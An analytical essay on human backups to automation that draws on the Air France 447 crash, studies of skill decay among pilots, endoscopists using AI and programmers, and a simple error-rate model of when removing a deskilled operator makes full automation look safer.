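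The flight director may have made the climb worse. It draws two bars on the main display to show the pilot which way to steer. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings became unreliable, but the system stayed on, so they came back whenever two readings agreed. They reappeared just before the long stall warning, set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and following them meant raising the nose slightly. The unreliable-airspeed procedure requires pilots to switch the flight director off, but this crew had not. The BEA thought it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow the bars, though it could not know where he was looking.

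Nothing in the cockpit displayed the angle of attack directly, even though the stall warning depends on it. The marker that normally shows the stall speed had disappeared when the computers rejected the speed data, so the only stall warning was a recorded voice and a chirping sound. These competed with another alert, which had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began.

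The stall warning also became misleading once the aircraft had stalled. When all the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. If the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning restarted. At least twice, he then pulled back and the warning stopped. This must have made the stall harder for the captain to recognize. But it cannot have caused the stall, because it began only after the aircraft had been stalled for some time, when, in the BEA's view, recovery was already doubtful.

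Other crews with the same displays and similar training survived, so neither the displays nor the training was enough on its own to cause the crash. The same is true of whatever manual skill pilots of that generation had lost. The design and training problems do explain why the aircraft had so little protection against one pilot's bad input. Skill decay may have made that input clumsier, but there is no way to tell from the record how much was due to decay and how much to surprise or to never having flown by hand at that altitude.

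### The manslaughter case

In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals and convicted both companies. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, the court called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.

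According to an Associated Press report published by LatestLY, *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*, Air France was accused of failing to train crews for iced probes despite knowing the risk. Airbus was accused of not doing enough to warn airlines urgently about the faults or to ensure that pilots received training. Both companies have denied criminal liability and said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court.

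Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) points out that the prosecution concentrated on the companies' conduct, whereas the crash investigators had found that the crew pushed the jet into a stall. Both accounts can be true, because the BEA does not assign blame and a pilot's mistake can be the immediate cause of a crash that a company should have prevented. Air France and Airbus had already decided to replace the type of probe fitted to the aircraft, and the first aircraft got its new ones on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. The conviction supports the view that the pilots lacked training and information, but it does not establish that they had forgotten how to fly.

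### What would the aircraft have done without pilots?

A BEA simulation partly supports the view that the passengers would have been safer during those four minutes with nobody at the controls. In the simulation, the pilot flying did not touch the stick, and the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its nose angle and altitude changed little. The simulation covers less than a minute of flight after the autopilot disconnected, because after that the real aircraft was outside the conditions the model could represent.

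Doing nothing would not have been safe for long. The autothrust had been slowing the aircraft slightly when it disconnected, so the thrust locked at a setting too low for level flight. In alternate law, an A330 with too little thrust slows down and eventually stalls even if nobody moves the stick. The wings also had to be kept level. The autopilot had disconnected because it lacked reliable airspeed readings, so removing the pilots would have left nothing to fly the aircraft.

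Engineers could have built automation to handle the loss of airspeed readings. The procedure for pilots requires only a fixed nose angle and thrust, and the aircraft measures its nose angle with inertial sensors that do not depend on the probes. An automatic system could hold those values until the speed readings returned, and both main readings had recovered within about 41 seconds. The BEA later calculated the aircraft's airspeed from its ground speed, the wind and the temperature, and the result matched the recorded value well. This would be harder to do in flight because the aircraft normally calculates the wind from its airspeed, so an automatic system would have to assume that the wind had not changed.

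Knowing when to trust the probes again is the difficult part. In two of the thirteen earlier events, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. An autopilot using a false speed can move the controls in ways that don't suit the real one. Comparing three probes protects against one faulty probe, but much less against a cloud that blocks all three.

After the crash, airlines replaced the speed sensors on similar fleets and gave pilots more training, according to MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026). Better sensors mean pilots have to take over in this way less often, and training makes them more likely to cope when they do. Neither change shows that the aircraft could do without a human backup.

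Flight 447 seems to support removing pilots only if we ignore the thirteen other crews who took over from the same automation and kept flying until it worked again. They did nothing remarkable, and a modest extension of the autopilot might have done the same. That depends on how the extended autopilot would behave with bad speed data, and the failure of Flight 447's three pilots is no evidence about that.

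## How much skill do operators lose?

People in several professions do worse without a machine once they get used to it, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much skill they lose. To measure the loss, researchers need to know how well the same people performed before, and they need a comparison group that kept working without the machine, because performance changes for many other reasons. The record of flight 447 contains neither, and studies of pilots and doctors usually lack at least one.

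### People who stop practising

The most general evidence is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues of how well people retain skills over periods without practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarizes it as finding that skills decay when people don't use them, and that cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy suffer more than physical ones.

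Operators under partial automation are still working, so we can't read this as a forecast for them. An airline pilot still lands the aircraft, and a doctor who uses AI to look for tumours still looks at the images, but they get less practice, or practice of a different kind. Gan and Gan also cite research on safety-critical professions, in which skill retention depended on people's initial training, their later practice and the complexity of the task. The rate of loss therefore probably varies even within one profession.

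### Pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at different levels of automation, ranging from automatic systems flying the aircraft to pilots steering by hand using raw instrument readings. The researchers recorded the share of tasks in which a pilot strayed from the intended speed, altitude or course by enough to matter in real operations.

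*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that pilots remained good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had lost more of the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Research in the 1970s found much the same in pilots returning from a break. They kept well-learned motor skills, but within a few months they were noticeably worse at remembering procedures, doing calculations and knowing where they were.

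Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores to show whether the weaker navigators had ever been better. The researchers also relied on the pilots' own accounts of how often they practised.

Other simulator tests suggest that hand-flying does suffer. Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. In 2016 Haslbeck and Hoermann published a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand, following instrument guidance down to the runway. According to Gan and Gan, recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

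This is hard to reconcile with pilots who rarely practised and still flew well by hand. What the researchers counted may explain the discrepancy, since a pilot can become rougher on the controls without making an operationally significant error. Sixteen pilots are also too few to reveal a modest difference between those who practise and those who don't.

The larger studies have a different weakness, because the researchers did not control how much practice each pilot got. Some pilots may fly by hand often because they are good at it and enjoy it. Long-haul pilots make few landings, as the pilot flying on flight 447 did, and may differ from short-haul pilots in other ways. Selecting the 126 pilots at random made them more representative of their colleagues but did not solve this problem.

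To estimate how much skill pilots as a group have lost, one would need to know how much they practise as well as exactly how practice affects skill. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

### Doctors who worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through a patient's large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used this rate to look for deskilling, the loss of skill that comes from handing work to a machine.

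At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed AI software that marks suspected growths on the endoscopist's screen. The centres were in a trial that used the software only on some dates, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

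Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma or a cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is very uncertain. The 19 endoscopists had certainly learned the job, since each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

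The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, and the endoscopists found eight cancers in the second period and six in the first. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest that the fall in detection was mainly in less advanced growths.

The study also shows how a machine can look better because the person has become worse. Before the software arrived, the doctors had a detection rate of 28.4 percent. In the second period, the same doctors' rate was 22.4 percent without AI and 25.3 percent with it. AI appears to help slightly if only the second period is considered, although a difference of this size could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy, because the doctors in the unaided group were also using AI on other days.

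The 25.3 percent detection rate with AI is also hard to reconcile with their interpretation. They cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the software helped that much and the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, one would expect the rate with AI to exceed 28.4 percent. Perhaps the software helped little in everyday use, or something else was lowering detection both with and without AI.

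### Why the fall does not prove a loss of skill

The Polish trial randomized the dates on which the software ran, which allows a fair comparison between AI days and other days. But all the doctors worked with AI, so Budzyń and colleagues had to compare one season with the next to find the effect of getting used to it. Anything else that changed between the two seasons could have caused the drop.

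The fall may partly reflect a change in the patients, because a detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how many adenomas the doctor notices. In the second period the patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of the patients.

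The centres also became busier with this kind of patient. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take people from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might explain the result. That is possible, but the doctors had also stopped doing screening colonoscopies, so their total workload may not have risen as much. I worry at least as much about the waiting list, because people who can wait may have fewer adenomas.

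Chance may also have enlarged the fall, a possibility Budzyń and colleagues raised themselves. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 percent, dropped by 12.1 percentage points, while the two that started at around 22 percent fell much less. A centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three even if nothing changes, an effect called regression to the mean.

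Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose much in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also suspected over-reliance, which could leave doctors less motivated and less focused when the software is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI, and a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor who has started waiting for marks on the screen may quickly go back to searching properly once someone points this out, whereas a doctor who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like needs retraining.

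Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a less worrying interpretation, which they call skill reallocation, in a letter that shares the study's main title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Endoscopists who trust the software to spot growths may pay less attention to each image and more to exposing the whole bowel lining or judging what they have found. This would not be harmful as long as hospitals preserved the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. But this interpretation is still a guess, because Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else.

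In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" and said that clinical trials must determine whether the effect is real. A trial could randomly assign half of a group of similar doctors to use AI for several months and then test everyone without it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) likewise concluded that existing studies do not establish how large any harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts.

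### What happened when the AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 followed the same doctors for longer and found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study, so the conflicting results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

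The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining, including an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not studied |
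| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not studied | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not studied | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Of the 13 participants, six ended lower than they started, five higher and two about the same.

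Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. If it faded without retraining, I think it was more likely a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. This would be reassuring about doctors who go back to unaided work for good, but less so about a human backup, who keeps using the machine and has to cope when it fails.

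The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against skill loss than it first appears. The experienced doctors' results are uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall in detection of about five percentage points, close to what the Polish study found. AI did not improve their detection even while they were using it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The doctors also estimated polyp sizes themselves.

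A longer study in Japan found no decline either. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital's endoscopists for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the other doctors' rates did not change significantly.

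Over three years, doctors could have improved for reasons unrelated to AI, and the researchers did not assign patients to rooms at random. They matched similar patients statistically, but the group without AI still had 31 invasive cancers, compared with 16 in the group with AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura attributed this mainly to differences between patients that the matching had missed. He also thought that doctors might have learned from the AI and applied those lessons in their unaided work, and he warned that studies of deskilling differ too much to allow a firm conclusion.

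### Programmers who never learned the skill

Programmers increasingly work as human backups. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now generates about three quarters of new code at Google, which is then submitted to engineers for approval. When that code is wrong, an engineer has to be able to read it and find the fault.

In 2026 Shen and Tamkin reported an experiment on programmers learning to use a new library of ready-made code. According to Singh and colleagues, those who leaned on AI were hardly any faster on average, and afterwards they were worse at reading and debugging code by themselves. Gan and Gan note that the outcome also depended on how the programmers used the AI.

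An experiment is better evidence about causes than a comparison of one season with the next. But these programmers were new to the library, so they ended up weaker because they had learned less, not because they had forgotten anything. Their results are little evidence of what happens to a programmer who has known a system for ten years and now only reviews changes to it. The experiment also doesn't show whether these programmers would have caught up with more use.

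In 2025, Bastani and colleagues found a similar problem among high-school students. Students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but after losing it they scored below classmates who had never used one. A teacher who saw only the work they did with the tutor would have thought they were the better students.

Experienced people can fail to learn too. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that experts over-rely on AI especially when they work slightly outside their own field. One of their examples is an experienced developer who uses an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, to write code in an unfamiliar language. That developer may be as good as ever in the languages they already know. The paper is an argument about how to design such systems and contains no measurements of its own.

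AI does not always hinder learning. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six endoscopists who had trained with or without AI, and reported better quality measures in the later work of those who had trained with it. Six people are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences between the trainees. Colonoscopy might plausibly differ from programming, though, because the software marks a possible growth and the trainee still has to look at it and decide what it is. A programming assistant can produce finished code, so the learner may never have to work out why it runs.

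### Which skills last

Well-learned manual control seems to last best, judging by Arthur and colleagues' meta-analysis, the older research on pilots and the 747 simulator tests. But some of that skill is still lost, since pilots with recent practice flew the better approach.

This is a problem for human backups, who depend heavily on the skills that fade sooner. A person reviewing an AI system's work has no controls to operate.

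Weaker unaided performance has been found often enough in pilots, doctors and learners that an organization should not assume its operators can take over as well as they could when the automation was introduced. For most jobs, nobody knows how fast skills decline. In a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, but such impressions cannot distinguish forgetting from inattention or from hiring people who never learned the skills. It is also unclear how quickly people recover. Gan and Gan found no evidence that isolates how a change in practice affects someone's later ability to detect errors unaided, or how long training takes to restore that ability. They propose testing the same people repeatedly and recording what work they do between tests.

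These studies also don't measure how well operators catch the automation's mistakes, which is what a backup is for. The endoscopists' detection rates cover all their unaided patients, including many whose growths the software would have marked correctly. A doctor whose overall rate has fallen by a fifth might still catch nearly all the growths that the software misses, if those are large and hidden behind a fold, or hardly any, if they are flat and pale and finding them takes the careful searching that the doctor has stopped doing.

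## When does a weak human backup make full automation look safer?

A weak human backup makes full automation look safer when the backup causes more errors than they correct. Removing that person lowers the error rate, even if the machine has not improved. Full automation can still be the wrong decision, because an organization that had kept its operators in practice might make fewer errors than the machine does alone.

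The argument can be expressed arithmetically with three rates. The *machine failure rate* (π) is the share of cases the machine gets wrong on its own. The *recovery rate* (r) is the share of those failures that the human backup corrects. The *harmful intervention rate* (i) is the share of cases the machine handles correctly that the backup turns into errors.

### Counting the errors

Without a backup, the error rate is π. With a backup, the errors are machine failures that the person did not correct, which make up π(1 − r) of all cases, and cases that the machine handled correctly but the person spoiled, which make up (1 − π)i.

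Error rate with a backup = π(1 − r) + (1 − π)i

The backup is worth having, as far as errors go, if this is less than π. That happens when πr is greater than (1 − π)i, or in words, when the backup rescues more cases than they spoil. Solving for π gives the condition

π > i / (r + i)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. A machine that fails less often than this does better alone.

In this invented example, a machine's failure rate stays at 1 percent while its human backup starts out practised and then loses skill. The counts are for 100,000 cases.

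| | Practised backup | Decayed backup | No backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate (r) | 80% | 20% | – |
| Harmful intervention rate (i) | 0.1% | 0.5% | – |
| Machine failures left uncorrected | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Correct cases spoiled | 99 | 495 | 0 |
| All errors | 299 | 1,295 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 0.30% | 1.30% | 1.00% |
| Break-even machine failure rate | about 0.12% | about 2.4% | – |

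The practised backup removes more than two thirds of the errors, while the backup whose skills have decayed adds 295. Someone who compares only the last two columns will conclude that the machine should run alone, because it makes fewer errors that way.

At a failure rate of 1 percent, there are 99 good cases for every failed one. To prevent more failures than it causes, a backup must therefore be more than 99 times as likely to rescue a failed case as to spoil a good one. This ratio is 800 for the practised backup but only 40 for the decayed one, which therefore causes more failures than it prevents. Because good cases are so common, even a small rise in the chance of spoiling one causes many extra failures.

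A backup who only stops paying attention never makes things worse in this model. If they never intervene, r and i are both zero and the error rate is the machine's own, so removing them saves a salary but prevents no errors. Even a backup who catches only 20 percent of failures reduces the total from 1,000 errors to 899 if they still spoil just 0.1 percent of good cases. The safety argument for removal therefore needs evidence that operators do harm when they step in, not just that they have become inattentive. The example's figures don't show what r and i are in real jobs.

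### A better machine or a worse person

Suppose instead that engineers improve the machine until it fails in only 0.1 percent of cases. The machine alone then makes 100 errors per 100,000 cases, and adding even a practised backup raises that to 120. An organization that removes the backup at this point does so because the machine has improved.

In the original example, the machine never improved. To justify removing the practised backup, its failure rate would have had to be below about 0.12 percent. After the backup's skills decayed, the limit rose to 2.4 percent, about twenty times higher. A machine that failed in 3 percent of cases would still do worse alone than with the decayed backup, who would bring the error rate down to about 2.9 percent.

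A more general model, from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), also has a threshold beyond which the machine should decide alone. It describes people who decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The recommendation helps to the extent that it contains information they lack, and does harm to the extent that they use it badly. In the model, people overlook that the AI may be relying on the same evidence as they are. For example, a doctor who has read a blood test may treat the AI's agreement as a second opinion, though the AI has only read the same test.

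As the AI improves, the best option depends on how much the two sources overlap. With little overlap, the person and the AI together do best at first, and later the AI alone does. With a great deal of overlap, the best option goes straight from the person alone to the AI alone. In either case, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. If people do learn, the AI has to be more capable before it does best alone. Skill decay should lower that threshold, although the main analysis treats people's use of AI as stagnant rather than getting worse.

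### Arguments for and against removing people

Norman comes closest to arguing for removing the human when he discusses cars. In a 2014 talk, he warned about partial automation and called full automation "the cure" for road accidents. But on his account, human weakness is a reason to avoid partial automation, which designers can do by automating either less or more. Norman (1990) wrote in *Problem of Automation* that automation should be made "less intelligent or more so". In *The Design of Future Things*, Norman (2007) proposed allowing no partial solutions in cars and using the technology to augment drivers instead. Which direction is better depends on how good the machine can be made, which can't be inferred from a driver's poor reactions.

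Some security executives now make a similar case about AI. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) quotes Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, as calling a human in the loop "not the solution for the long-term, certainly on scaled operations". She said her field relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour. But she preferred automated controls "that we can prove over time", so her argument also depends on the machine's reliability. A PayPal executive at the same conference said that, to respond faster, his company had done without human-led defences in some cases where it had high confidence.

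Eric Brandwine, a security vice-president at Amazon, said that people approving an AI agent's actions do a good job at first, then an adequate one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). He would replace repeated approvals with automatic limits on what an agent may do and hold the person who deployed it responsible for the result. This removes the human backup from individual decisions without assuming that the agent is reliable.

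Other authors see the same weakness but oppose removing the human. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", but they dispute that better-behaved AI will make oversight obsolete, because that would require advances nobody has demonstrated. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, calls the problem "an argument against assuming that human oversight maintains itself". Its author wants employers to give people regular practice without the AI, and wants rules requiring reviewers to demonstrate that they can override it. In the same IT Brew article, Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx said that an organization whose security isn't mature enough to take on more employees is "not mature enough to have AI controlling" its security.

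David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, rejects full autonomy as the goal. He told IEEE Spectrum that "the real frontier is collaboration", with different levels of autonomy at different moments under a human operator's control. Past experience in many fields supports his view, but MIT News reported him applying it to cars in 2015, before driverless taxi services existed. Later machines may not need people even though earlier ones did.

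Hardly anyone on either side claims that operators' weakness is enough by itself to justify removing them. Defenders of removal usually add that the machine is fast, predictable or well tested, and much of their case depends on those claims. The argument from weakness alone is more likely to appear when people compare options. Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013), an essay critical of this path, explains that once operators are deskilled, the alternative to more automation is to give a larger role to people who can no longer perform it, so "more automation always looks like the best option".

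### Compared with what?

In the example, removing the human is safer than keeping a decayed backup (1.00 percent against 1.30) but less safe than keeping a practised one (0.30 percent). The practised backup is a *maintained backup*, a human whose skill the organization keeps up through deliberate practice. If the comparison leaves out this option, an organization can neglect its operators and then cite the result as proof that it never needed them.

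But a maintained backup is a fair baseline only if someone can provide one. Practice costs money, and it may not restore the old recovery rate. The maintained backup in the example prevents 701 errors per 100,000 cases compared with the machine alone. If each error costs $1,000, it is worth spending up to $701,000 on that person's wages and training over those cases. If the backup costs more, the organization may reasonably choose the machine. It should then say that it is accepting 701 extra errors to save money, because "the machine is safer than our operators" suggests that it chose the machine for safety. The choice also depends on who bears the losses, since a company may save the training budget while its customers suffer the errors.

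Operators whose skills have decayed are much easier to judge as a backup, at least if all errors are equally bad. They draw a salary and increase the number of errors, so almost any alternative is better, including letting the machine run alone for the few months that operators spend retraining. A fix short of retraining may also be enough. With a recovery rate of 20 percent, these operators would become useful again if they spoiled fewer than about 0.2 percent of the cases the machine got right. Where there is time, requiring a second person to confirm each override might achieve that, even if nobody regains any skill.

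Keeping reviewers motivated also costs money, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which keeping people vigilant becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. As a simplified example, suppose an employer pays reviewers a bonus for each failure they catch. If the machine fails 1 percent of the time, a reviewer who would catch 80 percent of failures finds one in every 125 cases, so the bonus must cover the effort of checking 125 cases. If the machine fails 0.1 percent of the time, the bonus must cover 1,250 cases. Paying for overall accuracy instead would hardly help, because a reviewer who approved everything would then be right 99.9 percent of the time.

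This makes a human backup whose skills are maintained a less realistic baseline for very reliable machines, but a good machine is expensive too. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes economist Susan Athey's framework, in which AI that replaces people has to be extremely well trained, which may be prohibitively expensive. An organization that counts the cost of training its operators should also include the cost of a machine that can work without them.

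Another baseline is doing the job by hand. If practised people made errors in 0.6 percent of cases before the machine arrived, removing the decayed backup would lower the present error rate but still leave it higher than before the organization automated. That might be acceptable if the machine is much cheaper, but it would be hard to call it an advance in safety.

### What the average leaves out

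The formula treats every error as equally bad. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a more general rule for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses the probability that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how common failures are, and how much good or harm right and wrong decisions do. Accounting for harm can reverse the result here too. The backup with decayed skills rescues 200 cases and spoils 495, so they are still worth having if a machine failure does more than about two and a half times as much damage as a spoiled case. This might be true at a bank where a machine failure lets a theft through and a spoiled case is a legitimate payment held for a day.

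Rare disasters make the choice even more sensitive. Suppose one of the machine's 1,000 failures is a disaster that does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors. The machine alone then causes 1,999 units of harm. If the decayed backup catches that disaster half the time, perhaps because it is as obvious as an overflowing tank, the total with the backup is about 1,795, and removing the backup is a mistake. If the backup catches the disaster no more often than other failures, the total is about 2,094, and removing it is right. The average recovery rate is 20 percent in both cases, so we cannot use it to distinguish them. A backup can also cause a disaster, so giving rare events more weight does not always favour keeping people.

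Norman expected partly automated cars to have fewer accidents, but thought any accident that did happen was "apt to be a big one". Collins (2017), in *Getting the right human-machine mix*, raised the possibility that a new kind of failure, such as the crash of flight 447, is acceptable in exchange for better safety overall. It could be, if the total harm is lower, but a short trial cannot establish that. If a disaster occurs once in 100,000 cases on average, a trial of 50,000 cases has about a 60 percent chance of containing none.

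An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 copies of a machine each handle one case a day. A failure rate of 1 percent could mean ten failures every day, or none for 99 days and then 1,000 on the next because every copy has the same fault. The formula gives the same answer for both, but an emergency service that can handle ten failures a day may be unable to handle 1,000. A thousand practised operators, one for each copy, would rescue about 800 of those cases if they acted independently, but they might not, because people with the same training can make the same mistake. A single operator watching fifty copies could not take over all of them at once.

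A lower error rate can still mean more people harmed if the number of cases grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where mistakes do great harm, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Removing a human backup can have the same effect, because the backup often limits how many cases an organization can handle. In the invented example, the machine alone would make 3,000 errors if it could then process 300,000 cases, compared with 1,295 before removal. The extra cases also bring benefits, so the higher number of errors does not prove that removal is wrong.

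### How would anyone know the machine's failure rate?

The case for removal depends on π, and a decayed backup makes π hard to measure. If the organization counts a machine failure only when the backup corrects it, it will record failures in 0.8 percent of cases with a practised backup and 0.2 percent with a decayed one. The machine will seem to have become four times as reliable because the person has become worse at noticing its failures. Complaints or accidents will later reveal some of the missed failures, but others may never be traced to the machine.

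Agreement with the machine is no better as a measure. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk told IT Brew that organizations should log an AI's decisions and have a human review whether they would have made the same ones. As agreement approaches 100 percent, people feel confident about removing the human. In the invented example, the practised backup lets the machine's decision stand in 99.1 percent of cases and the decayed backup in 99.3 percent. Removing the human therefore looks safer when the backup's skills have decayed, and would look safest if the reviewer approved everything. Degges's method could work if skilled reviewers made their own decisions before seeing the AI's and someone then checked the disagreements against the outcomes.

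Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. This gives an estimate of r without waiting for real failures. To estimate i, an organization would also have to include cases known to be correct and count how many the reviewers wrongly change. Measuring the machine's own failure rate requires a separate, thorough check of a random sample of its work, by a method that does not rely on the tired reviewers.

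The rates may also depend on each other. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. If so, r falls as the machine improves and its errors become rarer, even if nobody loses any skill. Tests that plant errors frequently would also overestimate r.

### Removing people is hard to undo

A machine's failure rate can rise when conditions change. If π in the example rose from 1 percent to 5 percent, the machine alone would make errors in 5 percent of cases. The decayed backup would reduce that to about 4.5 percent, and a practised backup would reduce it to about 1.1 percent. Even the decayed backup would be worth having again. But by then the operators might have left, along with the people who would have noticed that the machine was getting worse.

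Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such a change next year. The expected error rate is 1.4 percent if removal is permanent, and about 1.0 percent if the organization can bring practised operators back as soon as conditions change. Being able to reverse the decision would therefore prevent about 390 expected errors per 100,000 cases, so the organization should be willing to spend some money to keep that ability, for instance by having a small group continue to do the work by hand. Keeping out-of-practice operators in place all year gives an expected error rate of 1.6 percent, which is worse than removing them permanently, because they preserve very little of the ability to return to skilled manual work.

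Macroresilience considers the move to near-complete automation almost impossible to reverse once a new generation of operators has taken over. Going back to the old tools would make matters worse, because the new operators have never used them. "Almost impossible" is probably too strong for jobs that people can learn in a few months. The claim is more plausible where learning the job takes years of supervised work and the supervisors have retired. This formula cannot be used to determine whether each round of skill loss leads to further delegation, because that depends on how the whole system develops over time.

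### Choices besides keeping or removing the person

Bainbridge's automatic shutdown avoids relying on either a rusty operator or a machine that keeps running after it fails. Suppose the machine in the example recognized 60 percent of its failures and stopped, but also stopped unnecessarily in 0.5 percent of the cases it would have handled correctly. Errors would fall to 0.4 percent, close to what the practised backup achieves, but about 1.1 percent of cases would end in a stop. That trade-off is good for a payment system, but an aircraft over the Atlantic can't simply stop. The shutdown also doesn't help with failures the machine does not recognize. In Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, the head of Amazon's cloud business compares an AI kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which nobody uses as their main protection. He sells the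 engineering he recommends instead, but the comparison is reasonable.

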